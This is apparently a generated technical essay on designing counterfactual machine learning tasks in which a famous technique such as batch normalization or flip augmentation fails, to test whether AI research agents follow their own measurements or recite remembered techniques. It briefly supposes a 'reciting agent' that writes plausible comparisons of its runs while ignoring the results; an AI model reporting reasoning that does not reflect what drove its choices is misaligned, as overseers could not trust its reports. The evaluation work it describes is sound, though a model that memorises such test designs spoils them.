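# Testing AI research agents on machine learning tasks where a famous technique fails

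## Why a good score cannot show whether an agent reasoned or remembered

A research agent is an AI system that, on its own, proposes a change, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. Machine learning suits such agents well because its experiments are code and the result is usually a number. Developers mostly judge an agent by how much it improves that number. The agent may have worked out from its experiments that a technique helps, or it may have remembered the technique from papers, tutorials and code in its training data. Anyone who hopes to give an agent an unsolved problem needs to tell which happened, because on such a problem there may be nothing useful to remember.

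One way to tell is to build a second version of the task, in which the well-known technique does nothing or does harm, and see whether the agent follows its own measurements. We call this technique the target technique. The version in which it helps is the original task, and the matched version in which it fails is the counterfactual variant.

### The research loop and a running example

Agents that run machine learning experiments from start to finish follow a loop that many developers call autoresearch. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as proposing an idea, writing the code, setting up the training runs, evaluating the result and proposing a further improvement. In a typical set-up, the agent may edit one training script. A program that it cannot edit supplies the data and computes the score, and each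 run has a time limit. A change stays only if it improves the score.

Suppose the task is to train an image classifier, and the starting network labels 80% of the validation images correctly. The agent adds batch normalization and trains again. Accuracy rises to 86%, and the agent keeps the change.

Batch normalization rescales the values passing through a layer of a neural network, one small batch of training examples at a time. It subtracts the batch mean from each value u and divides the result by the batch standard deviation, which gives a standardized value û. It then outputs γû + β, where the network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training. The method became famous for speeding up training. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) matched their best existing network for ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, in 7% of the training steps.

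Data augmentation is just as familiar. It creates extra training examples by altering existing ones in ways that should not change the correct answer. Flip augmentation, for example, mirrors a photograph from left to right. A mirrored cat is still a cat, so the network gets more varied examples without anyone having to label more photographs.

A language model trained on public text has very likely seen both techniques many times. An agent's prior is what it expects before it sees any result from the current task, and priors about machine learning are now fairly good. Bansal and colleagues had three models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight past Kaggle competitions (public machine learning contests), half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and its score, and the proposed edit, without running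 any code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes, and Kimi K3 did worst, at 69%.

The size of a change was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the real outcomes (R² = 0.49), and all five models underestimated the large changes. Even so, Bansal and colleagues estimate, under a simple statistical model, that running only the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea on the list. Image tasks were the hardest to predict, though a textbook technique such as batch normalization should be easier to predict than most of the 288.

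Current models can also learn from results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports how well language models rank untried changes to AI training and inference, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. The average across five research environments was 0.506 without past records and 0.774 with them. So the same system may have both a useful memory and a real ability to use evidence, and we would expect either to produce a rise in accuracy by adding batch normalization.

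The software around the agent can also make a score harder to interpret. In *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 18 machine learning research tasks, the framework picks the version of the code with the best validation score after the agent has used up its steps. This is sensible engineering, but it means that even an agent that ignored its results would have its worst ideas filtered out before the final test.

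### Two agents with the same record

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) formalises this ambiguity in a short proof. Its agents analyse scientific datasets, but the argument also applies to training runs. An agent receives a task x and works with evidence E. At each step it takes an action, such as running code, and gets an observation that depends on the action and on E. The sequence of actions and observations is the trajectory τ. The final answer depends on x, τ and the model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training. Evidence can therefore affect the answer only through the observations, but the model can use remembered knowledge without observing anything.

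Two different agents could have produced the batch normalization run. The checking agent keeps batch normalization if accuracy rises and removes it if accuracy falls. The reciting agent keeps it whatever happens. On the original task accuracy rises, so both agents make the same edit, start the same training run, read the same number and submit the same network. A grader that looks only at this task must therefore give them the same score.

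If the task is then changed so that batch normalization lowers accuracy, the checking agent removes it and the reciting agent leaves it in. No grader could have told the two apart using only the original evidence. Zhang and Li call this observational non-identifiability. For any run on the original evidence, there are two agents that would both produce it exactly but respond differently to some change in the evidence.

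Reading the log more closely does not solve this problem. The reciting agent might train the network with and without batch normalization, print both accuracies and write a sensible paragraph comparing them, yet it would still have kept the technique if the network had done better without it. Zhang and Li also cite earlier work in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its answer. Repeating the run does not help either, because the two agents behave alike on the original task every time. A log in which the agent tries several other ideas and drops the ones that fail is better evidence, but only that the agent heeds results on changes about which it may have had no strong expectation. It does have a strong expectation about batch normalization.

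The proof shows that a good run could come from an agent reciting from memory, but only experiments can show whether any real agent does this. On a set of biology questions, Zhang and Li found that Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. Accuracy fell to 41% when an answer counted only if the agent also responded properly to altered data.

### What the usual safeguards measure

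Most of the precautions benchmark designers take against memorization address contamination, the presence of a test's answers in the training data. Contamination is a smaller problem than the one described above.

The most common precaution against remembered answers is to use recent papers. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) chose five of the 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. They removed the new method from each paper's code and kept the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods to beat. They also restricted web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the supplied baseline in one of 15 runs.

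An agent that wins under these conditions has probably not recalled the withheld method, but it may well have recalled everything else. One of the five tasks is continual learning, in which a network has to learn new classes without losing the old ones. Across more than 20 runs on this task, every method the agents came up with followed one template under different names. It combined low-rank adapters, which train small add-on matrices instead of the whole network, with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered earlier. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute some of this similarity to the baseline code that the agents could see, so memory is not the only explanation. Still, a new task does not stop an agent from using an old technique. Using recent papers also gives only temporary protection against recall, since a model trained in 2026 may have read all five.

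A low score is just as hard to interpret, because an agent can know the answer and still score badly. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the withheld idea, its results mostly stayed below the baseline because it could not get the method to work properly in the time available.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used publication dates to test whether agents were remembering findings. Each agent receives a question from a published study, such as how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage sits in a long text, and must design the experiment and reach the finding itself. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. If agents were reciting from memory, they should score higher on papers published before the model's training cutoff.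 Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared scores on papers from before and after the cutoff for agents running on two OpenAI models.

| Model | Difficulty | F1 before cutoff (tasks) | F1 after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
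| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Scores are higher after the cutoff in three rows and lower in the other three, with as few as one task in a cell. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that contamination is not strong, but not as proof that it is absent, which seems fair. This comparison is impossible for batch normalization, because the technique dates from 2015 and no current model has an earlier cutoff. Wang and colleagues also argue that the structure of the tasks offers some protection, since even an agent that has seen the paper must write code, run it and draw its conclusions from the output. However, the reciting agent does write and run code, and it appears to draw its conclusions from the output.

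A more direct check is to forbid computation. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks in which agents try to reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers. To find out how many answers the models had memorized, Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and required a best guess on every task. Depending on the model, between 1.8% and 8.3% of the guesses were right, though they caution that this is not a strict upper bound on contamination. Even these small percentages matter because the scores with tools were also low. OpenAI's o3 averaged 16% with tools and about 8% without. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different numbers of attempts, but memory might account for a good part of o3's score.

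In a prior-only run, the agent must answer without data or experiments. This works well for astrophysics, where one task asks how many stars in a catalogue meet four conditions, and no agent would arrive at 864,268 by luck. But the question of whether batch normalization helps has only two or three possible answers, and the 82% figure for Opus 5.5 suggests that a strong model would usually pick the right one unaided. If it did, the run would show that the agent could have answered from memory, but not that it would disregard an experiment once it had one, since a good human engineer would also guess correctly and then check.

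Publication dates, blocked web pages and missing tools all affect what an agent could know beforehand. Separating this prior knowledge from what the agent finds out requires a task on which the two disagree.

### Counterfactual tasks

Counterfactual tasks in this sense come from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which treats a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w, called a world. A counterfactual task keeps f but changes w. For addition, the default world includes base 10, where 14 + 27 is 41. In base 9, which has no digit above 8, the sum is 42. Adding columns and carrying works the same way in both bases, so a model that has learned to add should do about equally well in each if the two are equally hard. A model that has mostly stored base-10 sums should do worse in base 9.

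A model may also give a wrong answer in base 9 because it didn't understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each task with a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the changed rule, which they called a counterfactual comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked for the next integer. The number after 18 in base 9 is 20, so if a model answers 19, its mistakes in addition are poor evidence about its ability to add.

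Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks in this way and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and an early Claude on them. In one, the models had to work with a fictional version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. On most tasks, the models beat chance under the changed rules but did much worse than under the default ones, often even when they passed the comprehension check. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) reports that they did no better than random guessing on the altered chess openings.

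Those scores are old and don't establish limits on current systems, but some of the details still matter for anyone designing a test. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so a world can be more or less counterfactual depending on how often it appears in the training data. Up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Models that did well in the default world also tended to do well in the changed one, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together. They also concede that equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Base 11, for example, needs an extra digit.

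A later test suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, does not by itself remove the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They then rewrote test problems so that each one stated a false rule, and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied that rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20, but the model calculated in the standard order.

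This result supports the conclusion that small models trained in this way can fall back on a memorized rule even when the prompt spells out a different one. Chen and colleagues overstate it by calling it definitive evidence of recitation. Problems with strange rules may be harder, and the order-of-operations case is a single example, though a striking one. Broken questions probably explain little of the drop, since three doctoral students audited 50 of the rewritten problems and found about 95% solvable.

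A research agent in a counterfactual variant gets no such notice. It has an ordinary task description and can learn only from its own training runs that batch normalization does harm here, which is closer to real research. Wu and colleagues' comprehension check does not apply, because there is no stated rule to understand. The designer has to show instead that an agent could discover the failure with the runs it has.

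As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to do this with a famous deep learning technique. *FML-bench* covers ten areas of machine learning, but its tasks involve ordinary improvements to a baseline, so there is no particular reason to expect standard methods to fail. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes small artificial tasks in which an invented rule connects the features to the labels. An agent has to find that rule in the data, but it has no reason to expect a different one. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses text games with hidden rules, where the feedback contradicts what an agent would expect. In one game, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Other researchers have altered the laws of physics and asked agents to work out the new ones. For now, any conclusions about an agent whose preferred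 technique has stopped working rest on related tests like these and on reversed data of the kind Zhang and Li used in biology.

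## Choosing a technique and building a task in which it fails

To build a counterfactual variant, a designer picks a target technique, decides whether the variant should make it useless or harmful, and changes the task accordingly. These choices depend on one another. For example, a technique that discards one kind of information fails badly only on a task that needs that information.

### Choosing the technique

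The designer should choose a technique that agents strongly expect to help, which in practice means one that years of papers and tutorials have recommended. The designer also has to understand why it works. Flip augmentation, for instance, relies on mirroring to preserve the label, so it should fail wherever mirroring changes it. When the mechanism is this clear, the designer can often work out the size of the failure before training anything.

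It helps if an agent can add or remove the technique in a single edit, because the designer can then easily tell from the log whether the agent was using it. "Careful tuning" would be a poor target because no single edit adds or removes it. Some other method must also work in the variant, since otherwise every agent scores badly and the designer learns little.

Published failures are a good source of candidate techniques, but the size of a failure can depend heavily on the model. Test-time augmentation, a popular technique, averages a trained network's predictions over many altered copies of an image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and medical image dataset. On images of tissue, averaging over 50 copies cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 87.0% to 55.4%. The accuracy of a simple fully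 connected network fell only from 50.4% to 49.9% on the same images. A designer who uses a published failure should therefore confirm it with the exact network that the agent will start from.

### Useless or harmful

The target technique makes results worse in a reversed version of a machine learning task and makes no measurable difference in a withdrawn version. Results from a withdrawn version are much harder for both the agent and its grader to interpret, even though it may look like the gentler test.

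Suppose that accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point because of random initial weights and data order. If batch normalization lowers accuracy by six points, comparing one run with it to one without will nearly always reveal the harm, since the difference between two single runs has a standard error of only about 1.4 points. If batch normalization makes no difference, the run with it will still score higher half the time. An agent that follows the usual rule of keeping any change that improves the score would then keep it in half of its attempts, without misreading its results. To estimate the difference to within half a point with 95% confidence, the agent would need about 31 runs with the technique and 31 without.

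Dropout is a natural candidate for a withdrawn version. It sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its training examples. This helps when training repeats the same examples many times. If training uses each example only once, there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) accordingly proposes a schedule that sets dropout to zero for the first pass through the data and raises it on later passes.

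Dropout may do some harm in that setting, however, rather than have no effect. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with one pass over the data and several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, but were only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for just the first 35% of training also gave worse results than not using it. On the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3, so a designer who wants a technique that has no effect should probably use a low rate and measure any remaining effect.

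Changing the number of passes over the training data can adjust how well a technique works. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) covers a technique, related to dropout, that randomly splits words into different pieces each time they appear. Compared with training without it, the technique changed the loss of small language models as follows, in bits per byte of text.

| Passes over the data | Change in loss |
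|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

The technique hurts slightly at one pass and helps considerably at 16, and its effect must cross zero somewhere between four and eight passes. A designer could use 16 passes for the original task, one pass for a reversed version, and a number near the crossing point for a withdrawn version. The harm at one pass is only about a seventh of the benefit at 16, so an agent would need more runs to detect it.

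Researchers who label a technique "ineffective" often mean only that they found no difference. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) calls an augmentation ineffective if its average score is within one standard error of the baseline, and effective or harmful if it is above or below that range. This is a reasonable way to choose augmentations, but a weak way to show that one is useless. If both averages come from the same number of equally noisy runs, a technique with no effect would be labeled ineffective only about 52% of the time, and would otherwise be labeled effective or harmful by chance.

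*MOO* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which models identify individual cows from photographs. Cows have different markings on each flank, so a mirrored left flank looks like a right flank that no real cow has. For a model trained on left flanks, flip augmentation didn't change the score on left views, which stayed at 0.99 out of 1, and the score on right views rose from 0.96 to 0.99. *MOO* treats this as no effect. Whether an agent should agree depends on how much the score varies between repeated runs.

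A designer can prepare the data so that a technique is useless. For example, if the designer rescales every input in advance to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a layer that performs the same rescaling changes nothing. But an agent that keeps the layer does no harm, and a good engineer might keep it out of caution. A reversed version gives a clearer answer and is the better one to build first.

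### Changing the task instead of the library code

The quickest way to make batch normalization fail would be to sabotage it, for example by editing the library so that the layer adds random noise to its output. Accuracy would then fall whenever an agent used the layer.

But a broken normalization layer is a bug, and the right response is to debug it. An agent that sees accuracy collapse and concludes "this layer normally helps, so something must be wrong with it" would be correct. It might spend its remaining runs looking for the fault, and a grader would record it as failing to abandon a failed technique. Another agent might delete the layer without investigating and get full marks. The test would then penalize the agent with the better diagnosis. A capable agent could also avoid the sabotage by writing its own layer in a few lines of code.

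If the designer changes the process that generates the data, the technique works as intended but doesn't help. An agent that expects it to help is then wrong about this task, and there is no fault to find. The agent can also work out why the technique fails, as a researcher would with a real dataset.

As a rule, every part of the variant should pass its own tests. The normalization layer should return the values its formula gives, the flip function should produce a mirror image, and the labels should be correct answers to the task's question. This rules out scrambling the labels, because mislabelled data is a bug, and an agent that tries to clean it up is behaving sensibly. Limits on memory or on the number of passes over the data are acceptable because real projects have them too.

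### Layer normalization and magnitude

Layer normalization is a relative of batch normalization that treats each example separately. For an input x with several values, it computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ and returns (x − μ)/σ, followed by a learned scale and shift. Now multiply the whole input by some positive number c. The mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so the output is

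(cx − cμ)/(cσ) = (x − μ)/σ.

Multiplying the input to layer normalization by a positive constant c doesn't change the output. For example, the input (1, 2, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, and layer normalization turns it into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The input (2, 4, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.63, and it gives the same output. Ba, Kiros and Hinton derived this property when they introduced the method in *Layer Normalization* (2016), and it is one reason the method keeps training stable.

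It also gives the designer an unusually clean pair of tasks, because the inputs can be identical and only the labels need to change. Each input is a pattern multiplied by a random strength, much as a recording contains a sound at some volume, and the strength is chosen independently of the pattern. In the original task, the label is the pattern, so layer normalization should help by removing irrelevant differences in strength. In the counterfactual variant, the label is whether the strength is above the median, which makes the two classes equal in size.

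A network that normalizes its raw input cannot learn the variant, because normalization leaves only the pattern, which carries no information about the label. Its best possible accuracy is 50%, regardless of its size or training time. A network without the normalization layer can learn the task easily.

The learned scale and shift in layer normalization cannot bring the magnitude back, as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. Layer normalization removes a different mean and standard deviation from every example, but it learns only one scale and one shift for each position in the input and applies them to all examples. Batch normalization removes one mean and one standard deviation per feature, shared by the whole dataset, so a learned scale and shift can in principle undo it exactly.

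Layer normalization therefore fails on the magnitude task, but batch normalization does not. If (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are in the same batch, batch normalization normalizes each position across the examples, the 1 with the 2, the 2 with the 4 and the 3 with the 6, so (2, 4, 6) still comes out larger. A designer who wants batch normalization to fail has to vary something other than magnitude.

Layer normalization can also preserve some information about magnitude because software adds a small constant ε, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This has no visible effect on ordinary inputs, but (0.001, 0.002, 0.003) becomes roughly (−0.31, 0, 0.31) instead of (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and a network could infer the input's magnitude from these smaller values. The designer should therefore keep the inputs well above this scale.

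The other detail is where the agent puts the layer. Many networks multiply the input by weights and add a constant, called a bias, before normalizing. Suppose the bias is (3, 0, 0) and the weights leave the input unchanged. Then (1, 2, 3) becomes (4, 2, 3), which normalizes to (1.22, −1.22, 0), while (2, 4, 6) becomes (5, 4, 6), which normalizes to (0, −1.22, 1.22). The normalized values now differ, so the task is learnable again. To guarantee the failure, the designer must either define the target technique as normalization of the raw input or supply a network with no bias before the first normalization layer.

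Some real tasks also have labels that depend on the magnitude of the input. A stronger earthquake shakes the ground harder, so the amplitude of a seismogram is an important clue to the earthquake's magnitude. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Earthquake Magnitude Estimation* (2019) describes a network that takes unnormalized recordings for this reason. *The transformer earthquake alerting model* (2020) describes a neater solution, which divides each recording by its peak value so far and passes the logarithm of that peak to a later part of the network. An agent that found either solution in the variant would have understood the problem.

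### Batch normalization and small batches

Batch normalization depends on the other examples in the batch, and this dependence becomes a weakness when there are few of them. Take one feature and a batch of two examples with distinct values a and b, where a is the smaller. Their mean is (a + b)/2 and their standard deviation is (b − a)/2, so a becomes

(a − (a + b)/2) / ((b − a)/2) = −1,

and b becomes +1. The gap between them makes no difference. The values 3 and 5 become −1 and +1, and so do 3 and 500. During training, the rest of the network learns only which of the two examples had the larger value.

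Suppose the label is 1 when the feature exceeds 100, and that half of the examples do. In half of the batches, the two examples have different labels, and predicting 1 for the example with the larger feature and 0 for the other gets both right. In the other half, the labels match, and the same rule gets one right and one wrong. So the best possible accuracy during training is 75%.

The result at test time can be quite different, because batch normalization then uses averages collected during training instead of the statistics of the current batch. If the feature is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, its mean is about 1,086. A network that has learned "above average means 1" will be wrong about every value between 100 and 1,086, which is about 26% of the examples. But if the feature is spread symmetrically around the threshold, "above average" is the right rule, and test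 accuracy could be nearly perfect despite the poor training figures. A designer who relied on the derivation alone might release a variant in which batch normalization works well.

Researchers have linked the small-batch weakness to this switch. They hypothesize that the statistics of small batches differ systematically from the averages the network uses later, according to the summary of earlier work in *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025).

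In image networks the effect is more gradual, because batch normalization pools its statistics over all positions in each image as well as over the batch. Wu and He (2018) made the classic measurement in *Group Normalization*. They trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet with eight GPUs and computed the statistics separately on each one. They varied the number of images per GPU, adjusted the learning rate in proportion and kept the number of passes over the data fixed. For comparison, they trained the same network with group normalization, which averages over groups of features within a single image and so does not depend on the rest of the batch.

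| Images per processor | Error with batch normalization | Error with group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

These results are already close to a matched pair. Batch normalization is better by half a point with 32 images per processor and worse by 10.6 points with two, and only the batch size differs. A memory limit is a realistic reason for the variant to use small batches, since Wu and He note that systems for detecting objects in high-resolution images can often fit only one or two images in memory at a time.

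Whether batch normalization counts as harmful depends on what the designer compares it with. Wu and He compared it with group normalization, not with an unnormalized network. If the agent starts from an unnormalized network that trains poorly, adding batch normalization might still improve the score at a batch size of two, and keeping it would be correct. The starting network for a reversed version should therefore already use group normalization or something equally good, so that switching to batch normalization lowers the score.

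*Geometry, Not Statistics* (Zaied, 2026) extends the range down to batches of a single image. Zaied trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalization on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy was 82.15% with batches of 512, 67.90% with batches of 8, and 1.10% with batches of 1, which is about the same as random guessing. Zaied's alternative replaces the normalization and the standard activation function with smooth curves applied to each value separately. It scored 83.25%, 80.69% and 76.23% at the same batch sizes. These figures are from individual runs, and Zaied completed only one run per setting for batches of four or fewer, but the 75-point gap at batch size 1 is far too large to be noise.

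The weakness is well documented, so an agent may remember it along with the technique. Layer normalization's failure on a magnitude task follows from its formula, but people warn about it less often, so it is the better choice if the designer wants the agent to rely on its own measurements.

### Flip augmentation and handedness

To make flip augmentation fail, the designer needs a task in which mirroring an image changes its correct label. Suppose each image shows a hand and the label is "left" or "right", with equal numbers of each. A mirrored left hand looks like a right hand. Flip augmentation mirrors each training image with probability p but doesn't change its label, so the label is correct with probability 1 − p.

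At a flip probability of p = 0.5, which is a common setting, half of the images that show a right hand are labeled "right" and half are labeled "left", so the network can do no better than chance. At p = 0.2, 80% of the labels are correct. With enough examples, a network can still learn the correct rule, but more slowly, because each label carries about 0.28 bits of information instead of 1. An agent that tried flips only at p = 0.2 might therefore see just a small drop in accuracy. The designer should fix p at 0.5 unless it is acceptable for the size of the harm to vary with the agent's settings.

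The equal class sizes matter too. If 70% of the hands were right hands, a network trained with flips could score 70% by always answering "right", and the technique would look mediocre even though it had kept the network from learning to tell left hands from right.

More general theory lets the designer set the size of the harm in advance. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies models that must give the same answer to an input and to its transformed copy. If the two have different true labels, the model must get one wrong, and its error is lowest when it gets the rarer one wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two such inputs account for 40% and 30% of the data, so the error is at least 30%. In the handedness task, every image and its mirror image are equally common and have opposite labels, so the minimum error is 50%.

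A designer can also mix images whose labels flip under mirroring with images whose labels do not. If the first kind makes up a fraction q of the dataset, a model that gives mirror images the same label can reach an accuracy of at most 1 − q/2, which is 90% when q is 20%. This is a special case of a bound in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which demonstrates the bound in an experiment with deliberately inverted labels. The bound strictly applies only to models that must treat mirror images alike, but training with flips at p = 0.5 strongly encourages a network to do so.

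Left and right hands are also convenient because an agent that only looked through the images would find nothing wrong with flip augmentation. It would have to consider the labels or measure the accuracy to find the problem. Flip augmentation assumes that mirrored images are as plausible as the originals. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how far real photographs violate this assumption, and they point out that hands as a group do not violate it, because left and right hands are about equally common.

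If the left hands in a handedness task are mirrored photographs of right hands, a network could solve the task by detecting the mirroring, without learning anything about hands. In the same work, Lin and colleagues trained networks to detect whether an Instagram photograph had been mirrored, and the networks were right 92% of the time. Part of the evidence was invisible to people, such as traces of JPEG compression near the edges of the image. With random cropping, which removes the most obvious traces, accuracy was still 80%, and it was 74% in a version of the training set without text. Photographing both hands, or drawing the images with a program, avoids the problem.

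An agent that notices the failure can turn flipping off, or it can swap the label whenever it flips an image, which makes the technique valid again and doubles the useful data. Engineers in other fields already adjust labels this way. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles* (2026) describes a network that estimates how fast a car is sliding sideways. Its augmentation mirrors the driving situation by reversing the sign of all sideways signals together. This cut the error by 11% and 9% on two cars that were not in the training data. Also swapping the left and right wheel speeds cut it by a further 3%, which is within the variation between runs.

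The mistake also happens by accident. The training code for *SIGMA* (2026), a system that marks which part of a picture an editing instruction has changed, flipped the pictures but not the instructions, so "the cup on the left" could refer to the wrong side. About 5.7% of the samples had instructions like this. Each picture was flipped with probability 0.5, so only about 2.9% of the training data were wrong, and the fix was to stop flipping those samples. An error that rare would make a poor counterfactual variant, because its effect on the overall score could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

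### Harm to some classes and harm with correct labels

Augmentation can also raise the average score while lowering the score on particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random cropping, which cuts out part of each training image and enlarges it. They varied the smallest permitted crop from the whole image down to 8% of it and averaged 20 runs at each setting. Stronger cropping improved average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

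A designer could make variants from this by keeping the images and the code and changing only the classes that count towards the score, but much of the harm was an artefact of the labels. Many ImageNet pictures fit more than one label. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with annotations that accept every reasonable answer, and the average drop across the 50 classes that had suffered most shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the best results, so a variant built around that class would have penalised agents for using a technique that worked.

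Some of the harm was real, and Kirichenko and colleagues traced it to confusion between classes. A tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel, but it keeps the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. The remedy is to crop the car images less. Balestriero and colleagues had tried applying augmentation only to the classes that it helped, without success. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened it for the classes that the network was wrongly predicting, and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%. This is an attractive case for testing research agents because the agent has to look beyond the class with low accuracy to find the cause.

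Augmentation can do harm even when it leaves every label correct. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the cats nearly always face left in both the training data and the final test. Flipping the images removes a useful clue. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) analyses this effect mathematically for ridge regression, a simple linear method. In this setting, augmentation always helps when there are more examples than features, but it can hurt when there are fewer, particularly if the features that the transformation preserves are strongly correlated with those it doesn't. Deep networks usually have more parameters than examples, but the result does not automatically carry over to them, so a designer would have to measure the harm. A task built this way would be a subtle variant, because the textbook argument for flips still appears to hold.

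### Candidate variants

The table lists the main candidates. If the effect was derived mathematically, the designer still has to confirm it by training the network that the agents will use.

| Technique | Change to the task | Expected effect | Alternative that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization of the raw input | The label depends only on the magnitude of the input | Accuracy at chance (derived) | Leave the input unnormalized, or supply the logarithm of the magnitude separately |
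| Batch normalization | A memory limit allows only two images per processor | Error of 34.7% instead of 23.6% (measured by Wu and He) | Group normalization, with an error of 24.1% |
| Flip augmentation at p = 0.5 | The label is left- or right-handedness, with balanced classes | Accuracy at chance (derived) | No flips, or swap the label with each flip |
| Random cropping | Only classes that resemble crops of another class count towards the score | Lower accuracy on those classes (measured by Kirichenko and colleagues) | Milder cropping of the class that attracts the wrong answers |
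| Test-time augmentation | The images show tissue or blood cells | Accuracy lower by up to 31.6 points (measured in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*) | One prediction from the unaltered image |
| Dropout | Training makes a single pass over the data | No benefit or slight harm (measured by Liu and colleagues) | No dropout |

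## Checking that the variant is fair and the failure can be discovered

Blaming an agent for keeping a failed technique is fair only if something else works better and the agent could have found that out with the runs it had. A designer can check both conditions before running any agent, using ordinary training runs and some arithmetic. It is harder to make sure the agent has no other way of knowing the answer.

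### A solver that does without the technique

A reference solver is a program that completes the task, written by someone who knows the answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend including one in any test of AI agents. They want an agent to be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. In a counterfactual variant, the reference solver must reach a good score without the target technique. For the handedness task, it could be the starting network trained without flips.

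Designers can easily skip this step, because a task that runs appears to work. For *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 generate machine learning research tasks. They accepted every task that ran from start to finish and returned a finite score, which gave them 555 tasks from 1,000 topics. They then had GPT-5 attempt each task up to 256 times. It never beat the supplied baseline on 195 of them, and on 72 of those it never produced a valid solution. Some of the 195 may be hard, and others may have no improvement to find. Such tasks did little damage here, because Cai and colleagues wanted training data and could discard the poor runs. A counterfactual variant with no improvement to find would ruin the result, because an agent that tries everything, finds nothing better and leaves batch normalization in place looks just like one that ignored its measurements.

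A reference solver proves that a solution exists, but its author already knew where to look. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games with hidden rules and goals, met a higher standard because at least one person solved each game on first seeing it. To test the variant in a similar way, a designer could give it to an engineer who doesn't know about the failure.

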